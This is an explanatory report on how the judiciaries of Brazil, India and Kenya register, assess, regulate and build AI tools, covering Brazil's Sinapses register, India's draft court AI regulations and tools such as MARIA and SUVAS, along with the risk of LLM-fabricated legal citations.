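# How courts and governments in the Global South build the capacity to govern AI

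## What governance capacity means and where courts and ministries start

Governance capacity is an institution's ability to know which artificial intelligence (AI) is in use under its authority, evaluate it, set rules for it and enforce them. Courts, ministries and regulators in the Global South, a loose political label for the countries of Latin America, Africa and much of Asia, are trying to build this ability while they adopt the technology. Brazil's judiciary issued its first AI rules in 2020 and replaced them in 2025. Kenya's judiciary published a draft policy in May 2026, and a committee of India's Supreme Court released draft regulations for the country's courts a month later. In all three countries, courts began using AI before the rules for it were finished.

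### The four abilities in a courtroom

A court has no obvious way of seeing when its judges use AI through private accounts. Brazilian judges took out private subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, found them useful and began applying them to their cases. Ferrari, a federal judge in Rio de Janeiro, describes this in *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*, a paper written for an Oxford institute in December 2025. Brazil's current rules therefore require the court's internal system to record that a judge used AI on a decision, whether or not the judge mentions it in the text.

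Judging means being able to tell whether a tool is good enough for its job. PIB's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the Indian government's press bureau, describes software that flags defects in electronic petitions. The registry of India's Supreme Court, which checks incoming filings, worked on it with the engineering institute IIT Madras and gave a limited group of advocates access for testing. To assess such a tool, someone in the registry has to compare its flags with the defects an experienced clerk would find, and count both misses and false alarms. Otherwise, the court has to rely on the developer's claims about how well the tool works.

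Rule-setting often starts after an embarrassing incident. Kenya's judiciary drafted rules on AI for judges, magistrates, lawyers and court staff after advocates filed documents that cited fake legal authorities, according to Radio Generation's *Judiciary cracks down on AI-Generated court filings after fake citations emerge*.

Enforcement means that a breach has consequences for someone. In February 2026 India's Supreme Court considered a case in which a trial court had relied on precedents fabricated by AI. The judges held that this was "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct with legal consequences, according to an Indian law firm's commentary on the legal directory Chambers.

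These abilities depend on one another, and a gap in one changes what an institution can sensibly do with the rest. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which administers and oversees the country's courts, chose to permit private chatbot subscriptions under conditions rather than ban them. Ferrari gives several reasons for this choice, and one is that a skilled user's unauthorised use is hard to detect, which would have made a ban harder to enforce than conditional permission.

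### What a language model is, and why it may invent a precedent

The chatbots in these examples are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that can write, summarise, translate and answer questions. Developers train them on very large amounts of text. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word fragment that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can produce fluent text on almost any subject, and developers train it further to follow instructions.

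A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which many separate tools run. A shop's customer-service chatbot and a judge's research assistant may use the same model with different instructions and documents. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, make the most capable models, so a court that builds its own AI tool usually builds only the layers on top of the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download its trained parameters, so a court can run it on its own machines and keep case files in the building. The court must then find the hardware and people to keep it running.

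Suppose a lawyer asks an LLM for a case showing that a landlord must give notice before an eviction. The model builds its answer fragment by fragment, choosing each one because it is likely given the text before it, without looking the case up. Legal citations have a very regular form (two party names, a year, a court, the abbreviation of a law report) and are common in the training text, so the model can produce a plausible one whether or not the case exists. The result is usually correct for a famous judgment, but for an obscure one it can be a fabricated citation, a reference to a judgment or law that does not exist. Lower-court rulings from Nairobi or Patna are probably much scarcer in the training text than those of the United States Supreme Court, so a Kenyan or Indian lawyer would be more likely to get a fabricated citation than an American one using the same tool.

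Developers can reduce the problem by having software search a database of real judgments and pass the results to the model. Brazil's labour courts took a similar approach with ChatJT, whose database contains the decisions of every labour court in the country. Ferrari expects this design to produce fewer invented answers than a general-purpose chatbot. But a model can still misstate what a genuine judgment held, and a reader who checks only that the case exists will miss the error.

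### Why courts reach for AI anyway

Courts have more cases than their judges can decide. Ferrari puts Brazil's backlog at 80 million cases, with settlement rates below 8% and judges averaging nine decisions per working day. In an eight-hour day, that is less than an hour per decision, including hearings, reading and all other work.

The 80 million figure dates from December 2024, when the CNJ counted 80.6 million, according to its annual statistical report, *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025). By the start of 2026 the total had fallen to 75,011,830, from about 84.4 million in 2023, according to CNJ data in Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). (The total for 2024 is also slightly lower in the later data, presumably because it was revised.) But the courts received about 40.7 million new cases in 2025, 61% more than in 2009, while the number of judges rose by 18% to 16,108,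 according to Campos (2026) in *Data Venia*, a newspaper column on the courts. That is roughly 2,500 new cases per judge, up from about 1,850 in 2009. The state is among the main litigants, especially in tax collection and in disputes over pensions and benefits, so a good part of the courts' workload comes from ministries and tax offices.

Edson Fachin, who presides over both the CNJ and the Supreme Federal Court, cited the 75 million pending cases in June 2026 when he launched Atalaia, an AI platform for spotting abusive and mass-produced lawsuits. The backlog is a fair reason to try such tools but weak evidence that they work. In 2024, the CNJ recorded what was then its largest fall in pending cases, before the labour courts launched ChatJT in March 2025.

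India's backlog is smaller relative to its population but is growing. More than 58 million cases were pending across all courts in November 2026, according to Mohanty's *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (2026) (a crore is ten million). The total was about 54 million at the end of 2025, the sum of the government figures in Clarion India's *Over 4.76 Crore Court Cases Pending Across India*. The Supreme Court had 95,718 pending cases on 1 August 2026, according to Supreme Court Observer's *July 2026* (2026), which is fewer than two in every thousand nationwide. Nearly nine in ten pending cases are in the district and subordinate courts, so even a very good AI tool that serves only the Supreme Court would barely reduce the backlog.

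Mohanty counts more than 7,300 vacant posts in the district courts and nearly 300 empty judgeships in the High Courts, the top courts of the states. S. R. Singh, a retired High Court judge whom Mohanty interviewed, blames the appointment process, because the government and senior judges know every retirement date years ahead but start looking for a successor only after the judge has gone. AI may speed up transcription or research for sitting judges, but it cannot fill vacancies, so software is not the obvious cure for the district courts either.

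Kenya's courts had 579,954 cases pending on 30 June 2026, down 2.5% in a year, and for the second year running they resolved more cases than they received, according to allAfrica's *Koome Reports 2.5pc Drop in Case Backlog* (2026). Chief Justice Martha Koome was concerned that 341,412 of the pending cases, about 59%, had been waiting for more than a year. That figure is hard to reconcile with the previous annual report, Kenya Judiciary's *The State of the Judiciary & the Administration of Justice* (2025), which put cases older than a year at 177,081. Since Koome also announced a 15.8% fall in this group, the judiciary has probably changed how it counts them. Knowing is the first part of governance capacity, and for courts it includes knowing their own caseload.

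Brazil has about one pending case for every three inhabitants, India one for every 25 and Kenya one for every hundred. Kenya's low ratio is not a reliable sign that its courts work well, because the backlog excludes people who cannot reach a court. Koome noted that 101 constituencies still had no magistrates' court.

### Who decides

In Brazil, the National Council of Justice (CNJ), an administrative organ within the judiciary, issues resolutions that apply to the state, federal, labour, electoral and military courts. They do not apply to the Supreme Federal Court, the country's most powerful court, even though its president also heads the council. The Supreme Federal Court therefore makes its own decisions about the AI tools it uses.

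India divides the governance of court AI among several bodies. The Supreme Court's AI Committee, led by a sitting judge of that court, oversees AI projects and reviews pilots before courts adopt them more widely. A separate eCommittee sets policy and strategy for court technology. The 25 High Courts carry out that policy and may adapt it to local needs. Some have set their own approaches to AI. Kerala's High Court bars generative AI from the drafting of judgments, while Gujarat's has put more weight on efficiency. The draft regulations of 3 June 2026 would bring more order to this arrangement. According to the Chambers commentary, they would create a permanent Apex Body at the Supreme Court, with judicial, technical and government members, and an AI committee in every High Court. Courts would need prior written approval from the body at their level before using an AI tool, even for a permitted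 purpose.

Kenya's judiciary has a single hierarchy headed by the Chief Justice, who also chairs the Judicial Service Commission, the constitutional body that recommends judges for appointment and hires and disciplines magistrates and court staff. In August 2025, Chief Justice Koome announced that the judiciary was developing an AI policy to safeguard "judicial independence, data privacy, and due process" (Kenya Judiciary, *Judiciary to leverage AI to enhance justice*, 2025). The draft policy would make a new AI Governance Committee responsible for overseeing, approving and monitoring AI systems (Kenya Judiciary, 2026). It was open for public comment in May 2026 (Ngugi, 2026). The courts started using AI before the policy was finished. They were using it to transcribe speech in the 2024/25 financial year and began piloting Mahakama AI, a legal research tool, the following year.

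### Rules before statutes

None of these judiciaries needed parliament to pass an AI law before it could act, for two reasons. The first is the separation of powers. If a government could decide which software a judge must use, or how, it would have a hand in judgments, many of them in cases to which the government is a party. Politicians often accept this boundary. Pandey (2026), *Over 96,000 Cases Pending In Supreme Court*, reports that India's law minister, answering a question about the backlog in July 2026, told parliament that the disposal of cases falls within the judiciary's exclusive domain. The second reason is that courts already control their own procedure and staff, so they can tell clerks how to use a chatbot much as they tell them how to handle a confidential file.

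Ferrari sees a practical advantage in CNJ resolutions being administrative acts, because the council can revise them far faster than a legislature can amend a statute. This speed matters when the technology changes every few months, but it also lets a council loosen a safeguard quickly and with little outside debate. Judges who write the rules for judges also have a personal interest in what those rules allow. This raises a question of legitimacy, meaning whether the people under a rule have good reason to accept it even when they dislike its content. Kenya's public consultation partly addresses this concern. An outside audit would also help, though India's draft would forbid courts to share source code or data with any outside auditor.

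A judiciary's authority also covers only the courts and the people who work in them. It can discipline a magistrate or sanction an advocate, but it cannot regulate the company that makes an AI model or the police force that uses AI in an investigation. It depends on others for money, and in India even the funds for court AI come from a government programme. Existing statutes, such as those on data protection, still apply to the judiciary.

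Ministries start with less freedom to act than courts. A ministry can instruct its own civil servants as soon as it notices a problem, but its powers come from legislation and it answers to elected politicians. To use AI in decisions about citizens, or to impose duties on private firms, it usually needs a legal basis that it cannot create itself.

### How far the label "Global South" reaches

Brazil, India and Kenya all have overloaded courts and rely to some extent on foreign technology. Their judges also study one another's work. According to CIO Africa, Kenya's policy drew on a tour of Brazil, India and Israel. Beyond these similarities, the label "Global South" obscures more about the three countries than it explains.

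Money is the most obvious difference. Income per person in Brazil is roughly four times that of India or Kenya. Brazil's judiciary cost a record 164 billion reais in 2025, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Gastos do Judiciário batem recorde e chegam a R$ 164 bilhões* (2026). Kenya's had 27.15 billion shillings for 2025/26, nearly 13 billion less than it said it needed. At about 5.5 reais and 129 shillings to the dollar, that is some 30 billion dollars for Brazil and 210 million for Kenya. Brazil spends around 400 dollars per pending case and Kenya around 360. But a team that can test an AI system costs much the same whether it serves 75 million cases or half a million, so only Brazil's judiciary can easily absorb the cost.

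Courts also differ in the technical staff they can draw on. Ferrari says that a judge who can program typically leads a Brazilian court project, supported by engineers from the court or the CNJ. India can call on the National Informatics Centre, a state computing agency, and IIT Madras. Kenya's judiciary had filled only 66% of its approved posts of all kinds by mid-2026. Under its digital justice plan, published by the Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, it was to get central components from Google Cloud, Cohere, OpenAI and Mozilla.

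India also has a much larger market than Kenya, with more than 1.4 billion people and an economy about thirty times the size. This gives a foreign AI company reason to adapt its product, or accept an awkward condition, to stay in India. Kenya on its own has much less bargaining power, which affects every contract its courts sign. Still, Kenya is not behind its neighbours. When judges from Ethiopia's Federal Supreme Court visited Nairobi in August 2025 to study electronic case management, the Kenyans offered them technical help.

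## Finding out which AI systems are already in use

A court or ministry can test and regulate only the AI it knows about, so it starts by listing the systems in use. A useful entry includes the system's name and purpose, who built it, who owns it and who in the institution is responsible for it. It also includes the underlying foundation model and its version, because the system may behave differently when the developer replaces that model, even if the institution has changed nothing.

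Most lists begin with systems that went through a budget, a contract or an IT department. A chatbot on a personal account goes through none of these, and even a tool that the court provides can spread in ways a list misses. Galf (2026) reports in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* that Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a judge in São Paulo, moved to a civil court in 2025 expecting to use AI to cope with the volume of cases. He asked colleagues, watched videos and worked out with his staff how to fit AI into their routine, and he insisted that they check everything. An inventory could record which tool they chose, but only the team knows at which steps and in which cases they use it.

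### Sinapses, Brazil's register

Brazil's judiciary keeps its national list of AI systems on a platform called Sinapses. It became a national platform in 2018 under a cooperation agreement, and analysts from the state court of Rondônia adapted it for other courts, according to the local news site Rondônia no Ar. Article 4 of CNJ's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) defines Sinapses as a system for storing, testing, training, distributing and auditing AI models. TRT4's *Introdução à Inteligência Artificial para o Poder Judiciário*, the outline of a course at a regional labour court, likens it to a market in which each court can build models and use those of others. A court may therefore find that another court has already built the model it wants.

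Under the resolution, a court that develops or buys a tool must first rate its risk (Article 9). Transcribing hearings and summarising documents are low-risk uses, while weighing contested evidence is high-risk. The resolution bans some uses, such as justifying a decision by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The court must publish its assessment on Sinapses before offering the tool on the judiciary's shared digital platform.

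The court must also register the tool (Article 24). It must register a low-risk tool before putting it into production, stating the tool's purpose and whether the court built it or contracted for it. It must register a high-risk tool before development begins and update the entry at each new phase or significant version. If a licence prevents the court from depositing the source code, the court must still name the language models, databases and other components, with their versions and providers. High-risk tools also need an impact assessment, a written study of how a system may affect people's rights, and the court must publish the findings on Sinapses in language the public can understand (Article 14).

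A court that finds discriminatory bias in a tool must correct the bias, and may suspend the tool in the meantime. If the court cannot remove the bias, it must withdraw the tool, cancel the registration and write a report giving its reasons (Article 8). The resolution allows independent review of that report but does not expressly require the court to publish it. Publication could help other courts learn from a tool that failed.

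This procedure's main weakness is that courts rate their own tools, and the two risk classes are hard to tell apart. Software that produces supporting text for a ruling is low-risk as long as the judge supervises and finishes the document. Software that reaches a conclusion about how the law applies to the facts is high-risk. But a draft ruling normally contains such a conclusion, so a court that wants to avoid an impact assessment can often argue for the lower rating. The CNJ's national AI committee can change a rating. It also monitors breaches of the resolution, but has no disciplinary role and can only refer them to the competent authority.

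### What the latest count found

The CNJ last counted court AI projects in November 2025. On 5 November its AI committee sent a circular to the state, federal and labour courts and gave them ten days to answer, according to the minutes (*Ata n. 2395889*, 2025). CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) reports that 51 of the 57 courts filled in an online form between 6 and 18 November, and that IT staff completed 78% of the responses. A second form covered each project separately.

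Forty-three courts reported a total of 157 AI projects, according to CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). Of the 157 projects, 92 were in regular use and 38 were in testing. Courts had started 128 of the 157 in 2024 or 2025. Generative AI, which produces text or other content, accounted for 82 of the 157.

Only 51 of the 157 projects were on Sinapses. Courts planned to register another 42, did not intend to register 21, and described 24 as incompatible with the platform or outside its scope. Answers for the remaining 19 are missing. When the AI committee discussed the results on 5 December, it put the number of registered projects at 55 and noted courts' low engagement with the platform, according to CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025). Courts had until March 2026 to bring existing projects into line with the new resolution,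 but CNJ's *Pesquisa uso da inteligência artificial (IA) no Poder Judiciário* (2024) had already described the duty to deposit models on Sinapses.

The risk ratings look just as unfinished. Courts rated 108 projects low-risk, six high-risk and one "medium risk", a class that does not exist in the resolution. They had not assessed another 40. Yet 56 projects generate text such as drafts, orders and judgments, and at least some of these probably come close to the high-risk definition.

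The total of 157 is also incomplete. The courts that did not answer include the state courts of Paraná and Pernambuco and the federal regional court for Brazil's three southern states. The CNJ did not send the circular to the electoral, military or superior courts, so their tools are missing too.

The CNJ's survey for 2023 listed 140 projects. *Mapeando Riscos da IA no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, from IDP, a university institute in Brasília, used the projects' descriptions on Sinapses to study their risks, which outsiders can do only if the register is public. The 2025 count includes only 29 projects that began in 2023 or earlier. Unless courts dated their projects differently the second time, more than a hundred of the 140 had disappeared from the list in two years. Some belonged to electoral courts, which the CNJ left out in 2025. Others may have ended, merged or gone unreported. The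 2025 count records only one discontinued project, so it cannot explain the difference.

Deciding what to count is part of the difficulty. Rondônia no Ar reports that the Rondônia court has 20 tools in use, more than any other state court. But that court is not among the 11 with the most projects in the 2025 count, even though five projects were enough to make that list. The article may describe an earlier period, or the court may group several tools into one project. A register needs a fixed unit of counting so that its totals can be compared from year to year.

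The AI committee responded with a plan for "Sinapses 2.0", which had a technical team and a budget by December 2025. Courts would update their entries continuously instead of answering a yearly survey, and would describe the systems they build, the systems they buy or share, and how they govern AI. This would keep the list more current but would not by itself give a reluctant court a reason to register. CNJ's *Resolução nº 674* (2026) amended the article on the AI committee in March 2026 but did not change the registration duties.

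### India's draft register

India's draft court regulations would spread the task over many more hands. Under Regulation 37 of the draft that the Supreme Court of India (2026) published for comment, each court would keep its own AI Register with seven kinds of entry:

- the AI systems approved for use
- the purpose and scope of each approval
- the provider and, where there is one, the vendor
- the date of approval and any conditions
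- the technical and ethical impact assessments
- the audits and their results
- the incidents connected with each system

This record is more detailed than the minimum entry for a low-risk tool in Brazil, mainly because it includes audits and incidents. But the draft's definition of "court" covers every court in the country, as well as tribunals and commissions that decide cases. If courts follow the wording literally, India will have thousands of registers. A new research centre would keep a central record of AI tools, though the draft does not require courts to send it their registers.

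Courts could leave some of the seven kinds of entry off their websites, because publication would be "subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security". Some exception is reasonable, since a public description of an unrepaired security flaw would help an attacker, but this wording is broad enough for a cautious registrar to withhold a vendor's name or a bad audit. Regulation 45 may be more useful to the public. It would require every High Court, tribunal and commission to publish a yearly report summarising its AI systems, audit results and incidents, and it does not include the exception. It does not mention the Supreme Court.

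The register would cover only approved systems, so it would omit any chatbot a judge uses without approval. Courts would have to declare their use of AI on a separate form, which could reveal some unapproved use. Officials would have a year after the regulations take effect to review the tools that courts already use. The comment period closed on 15 July 2026.

### Asking the people who use it

Brazil's 2025 survey shows that an institution can learn little about private accounts by asking its IT department. Twelve of the 51 courts said that their AI ran on personal accounts, half of them free and half paid. The licensing categories add up to 100%, so each court apparently gave only one answer. The other 39 courts chose an institutional licence or a system of their own, so the survey doesn't show how many of their judges also have a private subscription. Twenty-three courts had no formal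 guidance on personal use.

Resolution 615 addresses this gap in two ways. The first is that a judge who buys a subscription for court work must report on its use periodically to the local judicial oversight office, which passes the information to the national committee. This depends on judges being honest about their use. The second is an automatic log in the court's internal system. In November 2025 only 16 of the 51 courts had one, while 18 said the question did not apply to them because their AI was not generative. Such a log can also easily miss text that a judge has copied from a chatbot in another window.

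Surveys of users give a better idea of the scale. In the CNJ's 2024 survey, about half of judges and court staff reported having used generative AI, according to *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juizes Brasileiros* (2026), a summary by the Brazilian law firm Justen. A clerk who tried ChatGPT once counts as much as a judge who drafts with it every day, so the result is a poor guide to how many rulings involved AI.

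*Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports newer CNJ data showing that use of AI by judges has soared but that only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it. The rest are not necessarily breaking any rule, because disclosure is optional according to a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges, described in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026). The log is therefore more important, since the parties will seldom learn from the judgment that AI was used.

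The best-known survey outside Brazil is UNESCO's, published in 2024, which covered 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other legal workers in 96 countries. Of these respondents, 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. An average of about six respondents per country is too few to draw conclusions about any one judiciary, and people with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer. Still, the survey suggests that the Brazilian result is not unusual.

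### How a missing tool comes to light

Purchasing records are one way to check a list of AI systems. In the Brazilian survey, 28 courts said they used institutional licences they had bought, yet courts described only nine of the 157 projects as bought on the market. Some of those licences provide the model for an in-house tool, and others are probably for general assistants that nobody at the court thought of as a "project". An auditor who compared contracts and tender notices with Sinapses would find these assistants quickly.

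Members of parliament can also ask ministers which AI systems are in use. In March 2025, India's law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, answered a question in the upper house by describing the Supreme Court's defect-checking software. Such questions work best for official tools, because a minister can only pass on what the court tells the ministry.

Unofficial use of AI tends to come to light when it causes mistakes. The Indian trial court that relied on fabricated precedents came to the Supreme Court's attention because the precedents did not exist. If the chatbot had cited real ones, the case would probably have left no sign that anyone had used AI. Scandals therefore reveal careless users more often than careful ones.

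Researchers outside government can compile lists of AI systems. A team at the Universidad de los Andes (Uniandes) in Bogotá maintains a repository of those used in Latin America and the Caribbean. Because it covers many countries, it allows comparisons that a single government's register cannot. But the team cannot inspect a ministry's computers and has to interpret the documents it finds. For example, Uniandes' *Guidelines for the Development, Use and Governance of Solutions*, an entry on Resolution 615 in the university's companion collection of AI rules, classes the resolution as mandatory and in force. It also lists the resolution as not covering the end of a system's life, although Article 8 sets out when courts should withdraw a tool and cancel its registration.

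## Building tools in-house

An in-house tool is one that a public body designs and controls itself, even if an outside foundation model does most of the processing. A court can therefore own a tool that it could not run alone. In the CNJ's 2025 count of 157 AI projects in Brazil's courts, court staff built 99 without an outside partner, and courts own 133.

### The layers of an in-house tool

MARIA, a writing tool that Brazil's Supreme Federal Court began using on 16 December 2024, is one example, according to MercoPress' *Brazil's STF launches AI writing tool* (2024). One of its main tasks is to draft headnotes, the official summaries that Brazilian courts publish with judgments by several judges. Lawyers often cite these instead of the full text. *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Burgos, 2026) reports an interview with the member of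 the court's IT department responsible for MARIA.

The top layer of MARIA is the staff interface, which the court built into its own case system, so a clerk can turn a justice's opinion into a draft headnote without copying it into another program. Beneath it, fixed written instructions set out how a headnote should look, based on the CNJ's manual. IT staff write these instructions and revise them often.

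The court uses Google's Gemini as MARIA's foundation model without fine-tuning it, that is, without training it further on the court's own examples. The court reaches Gemini over a network connection, so the text of each opinion leaves the court's own systems. Google's agreement not to retain the data was the main reason the court chose Gemini.

The court therefore controls the upper layers and Google controls the lower ones. The court got a capable model without paying to train one, but Google can change or retire a version of Gemini when it chooses. National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) proposes that India approve foundation models separately from the tools built on them, because a dozen court tools may rely on one model. A significant update to the model would cancel the approval and trigger a quick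 reassessment.

Official figures on where courts host their AI tools don't always show where the underlying models run. In the CNJ's count, 104 of the 157 projects ran on a court's own servers and 33 in a public cloud. But 24 of the 51 courts that answered the CNJ's general survey used Gemini and 21 used OpenAI's GPT models, which normally run on the companies' servers or in a commercial cloud. Some of the 104 projects probably run only the interface on the court's servers and send the text elsewhere. This matters because 75 of the 157 projects handle confidential data at least occasionally. Surveys should record where the model runs as well as where the court hosts the tool.

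### What a court has to supply

A court that builds its own tools needs usable data. Brazil's courts keep their records in many case systems, so the state court of Rondônia and the CNJ developed a shared store called Codex. *Inteligência Artificial* (Salomão, Tauk and colleagues, 2023) describes how software extracts data from each system, arranges it in a common structure and puts it in a central repository that can feed AI models. Only 29 of the 157 projects used Codex in 2025. Project teams named poor or unavailable data as a main obstacle 60 times, as often as technical and infrastructure limits. About a third of the courts had a formal process for checking and cleaning data before use.

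Engineers are also scarce. Sixteen of the 51 courts had a team that worked only on AI, 18 had one that also worked on other projects and 13 had no dedicated team. The CNJ considers the shortage of specialists the courts' most critical problem.

Even a court that runs every layer of its AI systems itself depends on the world market for chips, so equipment can be hard to get even when there is money for it. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional federal law, bought machines for AI to expand its own capacity and depend less on outsiders, according to the minutes of its technology committee, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2025). A worldwide shortage of memory and storage chips then delayed delivery, which the court expected by June, according to the STJ minutes for January 2026. The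 court also had to move two specialists from other work to support the machines. By August it was using them to search its case files and to look for prompt injection, which is hidden commands planted in a document to manipulate an AI system, according to that month's minutes.

When a court builds its own AI tool, someone in the court must be responsible for deciding what the tool should do and whether a new version is good enough. At Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, analysts from several justices' offices work with the IT department on the court's AI tool, MARIA. At Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the judge who chairs the technology committee wants the committee to review every contract twice, before the contracting process starts and before anyone signs.

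Tools built in-house need upkeep after launch. In December 2025, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) had to move one of its core systems to new technology because support for the old technology had ended, and it warned of temporary instability. Of Brazil's 157 projects, 73 received regular updates and 12 had received none since they went into use.

### VICTOR, Athos and MARIA

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court started its first AI system, VICTOR, with the University of Brasília in 2018 to screen appeals on constitutional questions. The court hears such an appeal only if the question matters beyond the parties, and it groups these questions into themes. VICTOR suggests which theme a new appeal belongs to. Such classifiers learn the wording typical of each group from cases that staff have already sorted. Because a classifier only chooses from a fixed list, it cannot fabricate a citation,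 but it also cannot recognise a new theme until someone supplies examples.

The best-known claim about VICTOR, which Burgos cites from an earlier study, is that it cut the screening time for an appeal from 44 minutes to five seconds. This compares a person's working time with a computer's running time, so it leaves out the minutes a clerk spends checking the suggestion. It is also unclear how much the court still uses VICTOR. Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) list it among Brazil's tools in a white paper for India's Supreme Court, but Burgos describes the Brazilian court as having moved on from systems like VICTOR to generative AI.

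Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) introduced the Athos software in 2019 to find cases that raise the same legal question. The court can decide a few representative appeals from such a group and apply the result to the rest. According to an STJ manual, staff enter a legal proposition and some model cases, and Athos groups similar cases for them to examine. Software of this kind usually converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and then compares the lists.

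Athos was still in use in 2024, when the STJ (2024) described how staff share its groups of cases with the unit that manages precedents. Yet the STJ minutes for May 2026 show that the technology committee was still discussing the need to automate the grouping of cases by theme. Athos, as the manual describes it, depends on staff knowing which question to look for. The committee also wanted to stop identical cases from going to different judges, which requires the court to group cases as they arrive. The STJ is extending its data extraction to about 30 million documents for this purpose.

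MARIA also drafts summaries of the proceedings in some appeals, and in 2025 the court added a grammar check and a search for related precedents. The news site Itabira Online says that companies chosen through a public call helped develop it, while Burgos describes it as the IT department's own work. The two accounts may describe different stages of its development.

Burgos had MARIA draft headnotes for 17 constitutional cases and compared them with the published ones. MARIA's headnotes were about as faithful to the opinions as the human-written ones, and only one contained an invented fact. They were less concise, partly by design, because the developers think reviewers can delete text more easily than they can add what is missing. Two cases with identical opinions received different headnotes. Seventeen cases of one type are too few to estimate how often MARIA makes rare errors, but most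 court-built tools have less public evidence.

### India's court tools

India's Supreme Court launched the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency (SUPACE) in April 2021 to extract the facts from case files, find relevant precedents and summarise the issues for judges. In March 2025 the government told parliament that SUPACE was experimental and might go into use once the court had bought specialised processors (Ministry of Law and Justice, *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management*, 2025). It gave almost the same answer in August (Ministry of Law and Justice, *AI in Legal System*, 2025). SUPACE was still experimental in February 2026, according to PIB, and National Law University, Jodhpur described it as a pilot in July, more than five years after the launch.

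SUVAS, a translation tool that the court launched in November 2019, has had far more use. Its developers trained it on legal texts, and the court now works on translation with the National Informatics Centre. Bhaskar and colleagues report that SUVAS helped translate about 36,000 Supreme Court judgments into 19 Indian languages in 2023. It is unclear whether each judgment was translated into every language. Even one translation per judgment would come to about 100 a day, so careful human review, rather than the software, probably limits how much the court can publish safely. Committees at the Supreme Court and the High Courts oversee quality. The Ministry of Law and Justice lists translation accuracy among the main challenges of using AI in courts.

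The eCourts project, India's national programme for court technology, developed the Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA), a generative AI tool for judges. LegRAA draws on more than 36,000 Supreme Court judgments to produce briefs, summaries by issue and lists of precedents. Digital Courts 2.1, from the same project, shows a judge all the information on a case on one screen. It includes SHRUTI, which converts dictation into text, and PANINI, which translates. The undated Tech Observer article *Supreme Court tests AI tools with IIT Madras under eCourts project* reports that LegRAA and Digital Courts 2.1 were in controlled pilots and that each High Court would decide how to use them.

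Tech Observer also reports that the two tools use only court data. For LegRAA, this is probably true of the documents it searches but not of all the data used to train its model. At 10,000 words each, 36,000 judgments would come to 360 million words, while developers train large models on trillions. A tool that writes fluently is therefore almost certainly built on a general model. Neither PIB nor Bhaskar and colleagues name that model, although a judge would need to know which it is to assess what the tool might get wrong.

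The registry of India's Supreme Court and IIT Madras developed a tool that detects defects in filings. They trained it on thousands of past filings to recognise missing annexes, wrong formatting and incomplete affidavits, so that lawyers can correct a petition before a clerk rejects it. The registry had opened the prototype to 200 advocates by March 2025, and the number was the same in August. In February 2026, the government's Press Information Bureau still described the tool as a pilot.

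Courts in India can also use Bhashini, a government language platform that converts speech into text and creates audio versions of documents. It is a public alternative to a commercial language model and serves many institutions besides courts. The evidence that Brazilian courts use a national model is less clear. Twelve courts told the CNJ in a survey that they used "their own model or another", but this category also covers any commercial product the survey did not list.

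### Kenya's transcription pilot

In its 2024/25 financial year, Kenya's judiciary was using AI to transcribe speech. This spares magistrates from writing down evidence by hand, and others can check the transcript against the recording. But witnesses often switch between Swahili, English and a local language in the same answer, and speech recognition works best in languages with many recorded examples. Mozilla, one of the foreign suppliers in the judiciary's digital justice plan, runs Common Voice, a public collection of recordings that includes Swahili.

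A pilot for Kenya should measure transcription errors separately for each language and for mixed speech. An average over all hearings could hide a high error rate for witnesses who speak neither English nor standard Swahili. Their testimony is also the hardest for an appeal court to reconstruct.

### Which layers are foreign

All these tools depend on a mostly foreign chip industry, so the table mentions processors only where they have delayed a project. "Unnamed" means the public descriptions discussed above do not identify the layer.

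| Tool | Layers under domestic control | Foreign or unnamed layers |
|---|---|---|
| VICTOR | Classifier, developed with the University of Brasília | No rented foundation model; servers unnamed |
| MARIA | Interface and instructions | Gemini, on outside servers |
| Athos | Grouping software and the staff who operate it | Underlying language software unnamed |
| SUPACE | Design of the portal | Processors awaited; model unnamed |
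| SUVAS | Training on legal texts and review of translations | Starting model and servers unnamed |
| LegRAA | Database of judgments | Foundation model and servers unnamed |
| Digital Courts 2.1 | Interface, dictation and translation functions | Models beneath dictation and translation unnamed |
| Filing-defect tool | Training on past filings, with IIT Madras | Starting model and servers unnamed |
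| Kenyan transcription | Recordings and checking of transcripts | Digital justice plan relies on Google Cloud, Cohere, OpenAI and Mozilla |

Older, narrower tools tend to use fewer foreign components. In 2018, courts could train a classifier on their own cases, but a modern text generator needs far more data and computing than any court has. The move from VICTOR to MARIA gave the Supreme Federal Court a more versatile tool but made the court more dependent on a supplier.

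### When to build, and what downloadable models change

Building in-house makes the most sense when control over a tool affects the quality of justice. A court can fit its own tool to its procedures, decide who has access and fix faults without waiting for a supplier. It can keep sealed files away from outsiders if it also runs the model itself. It can also serve languages that offer companies little profit, as SUVAS does by translating judgments into Khasi and Santali. Bhaskar and colleagues include in-house tools among the safeguards they recommend for India's courts.

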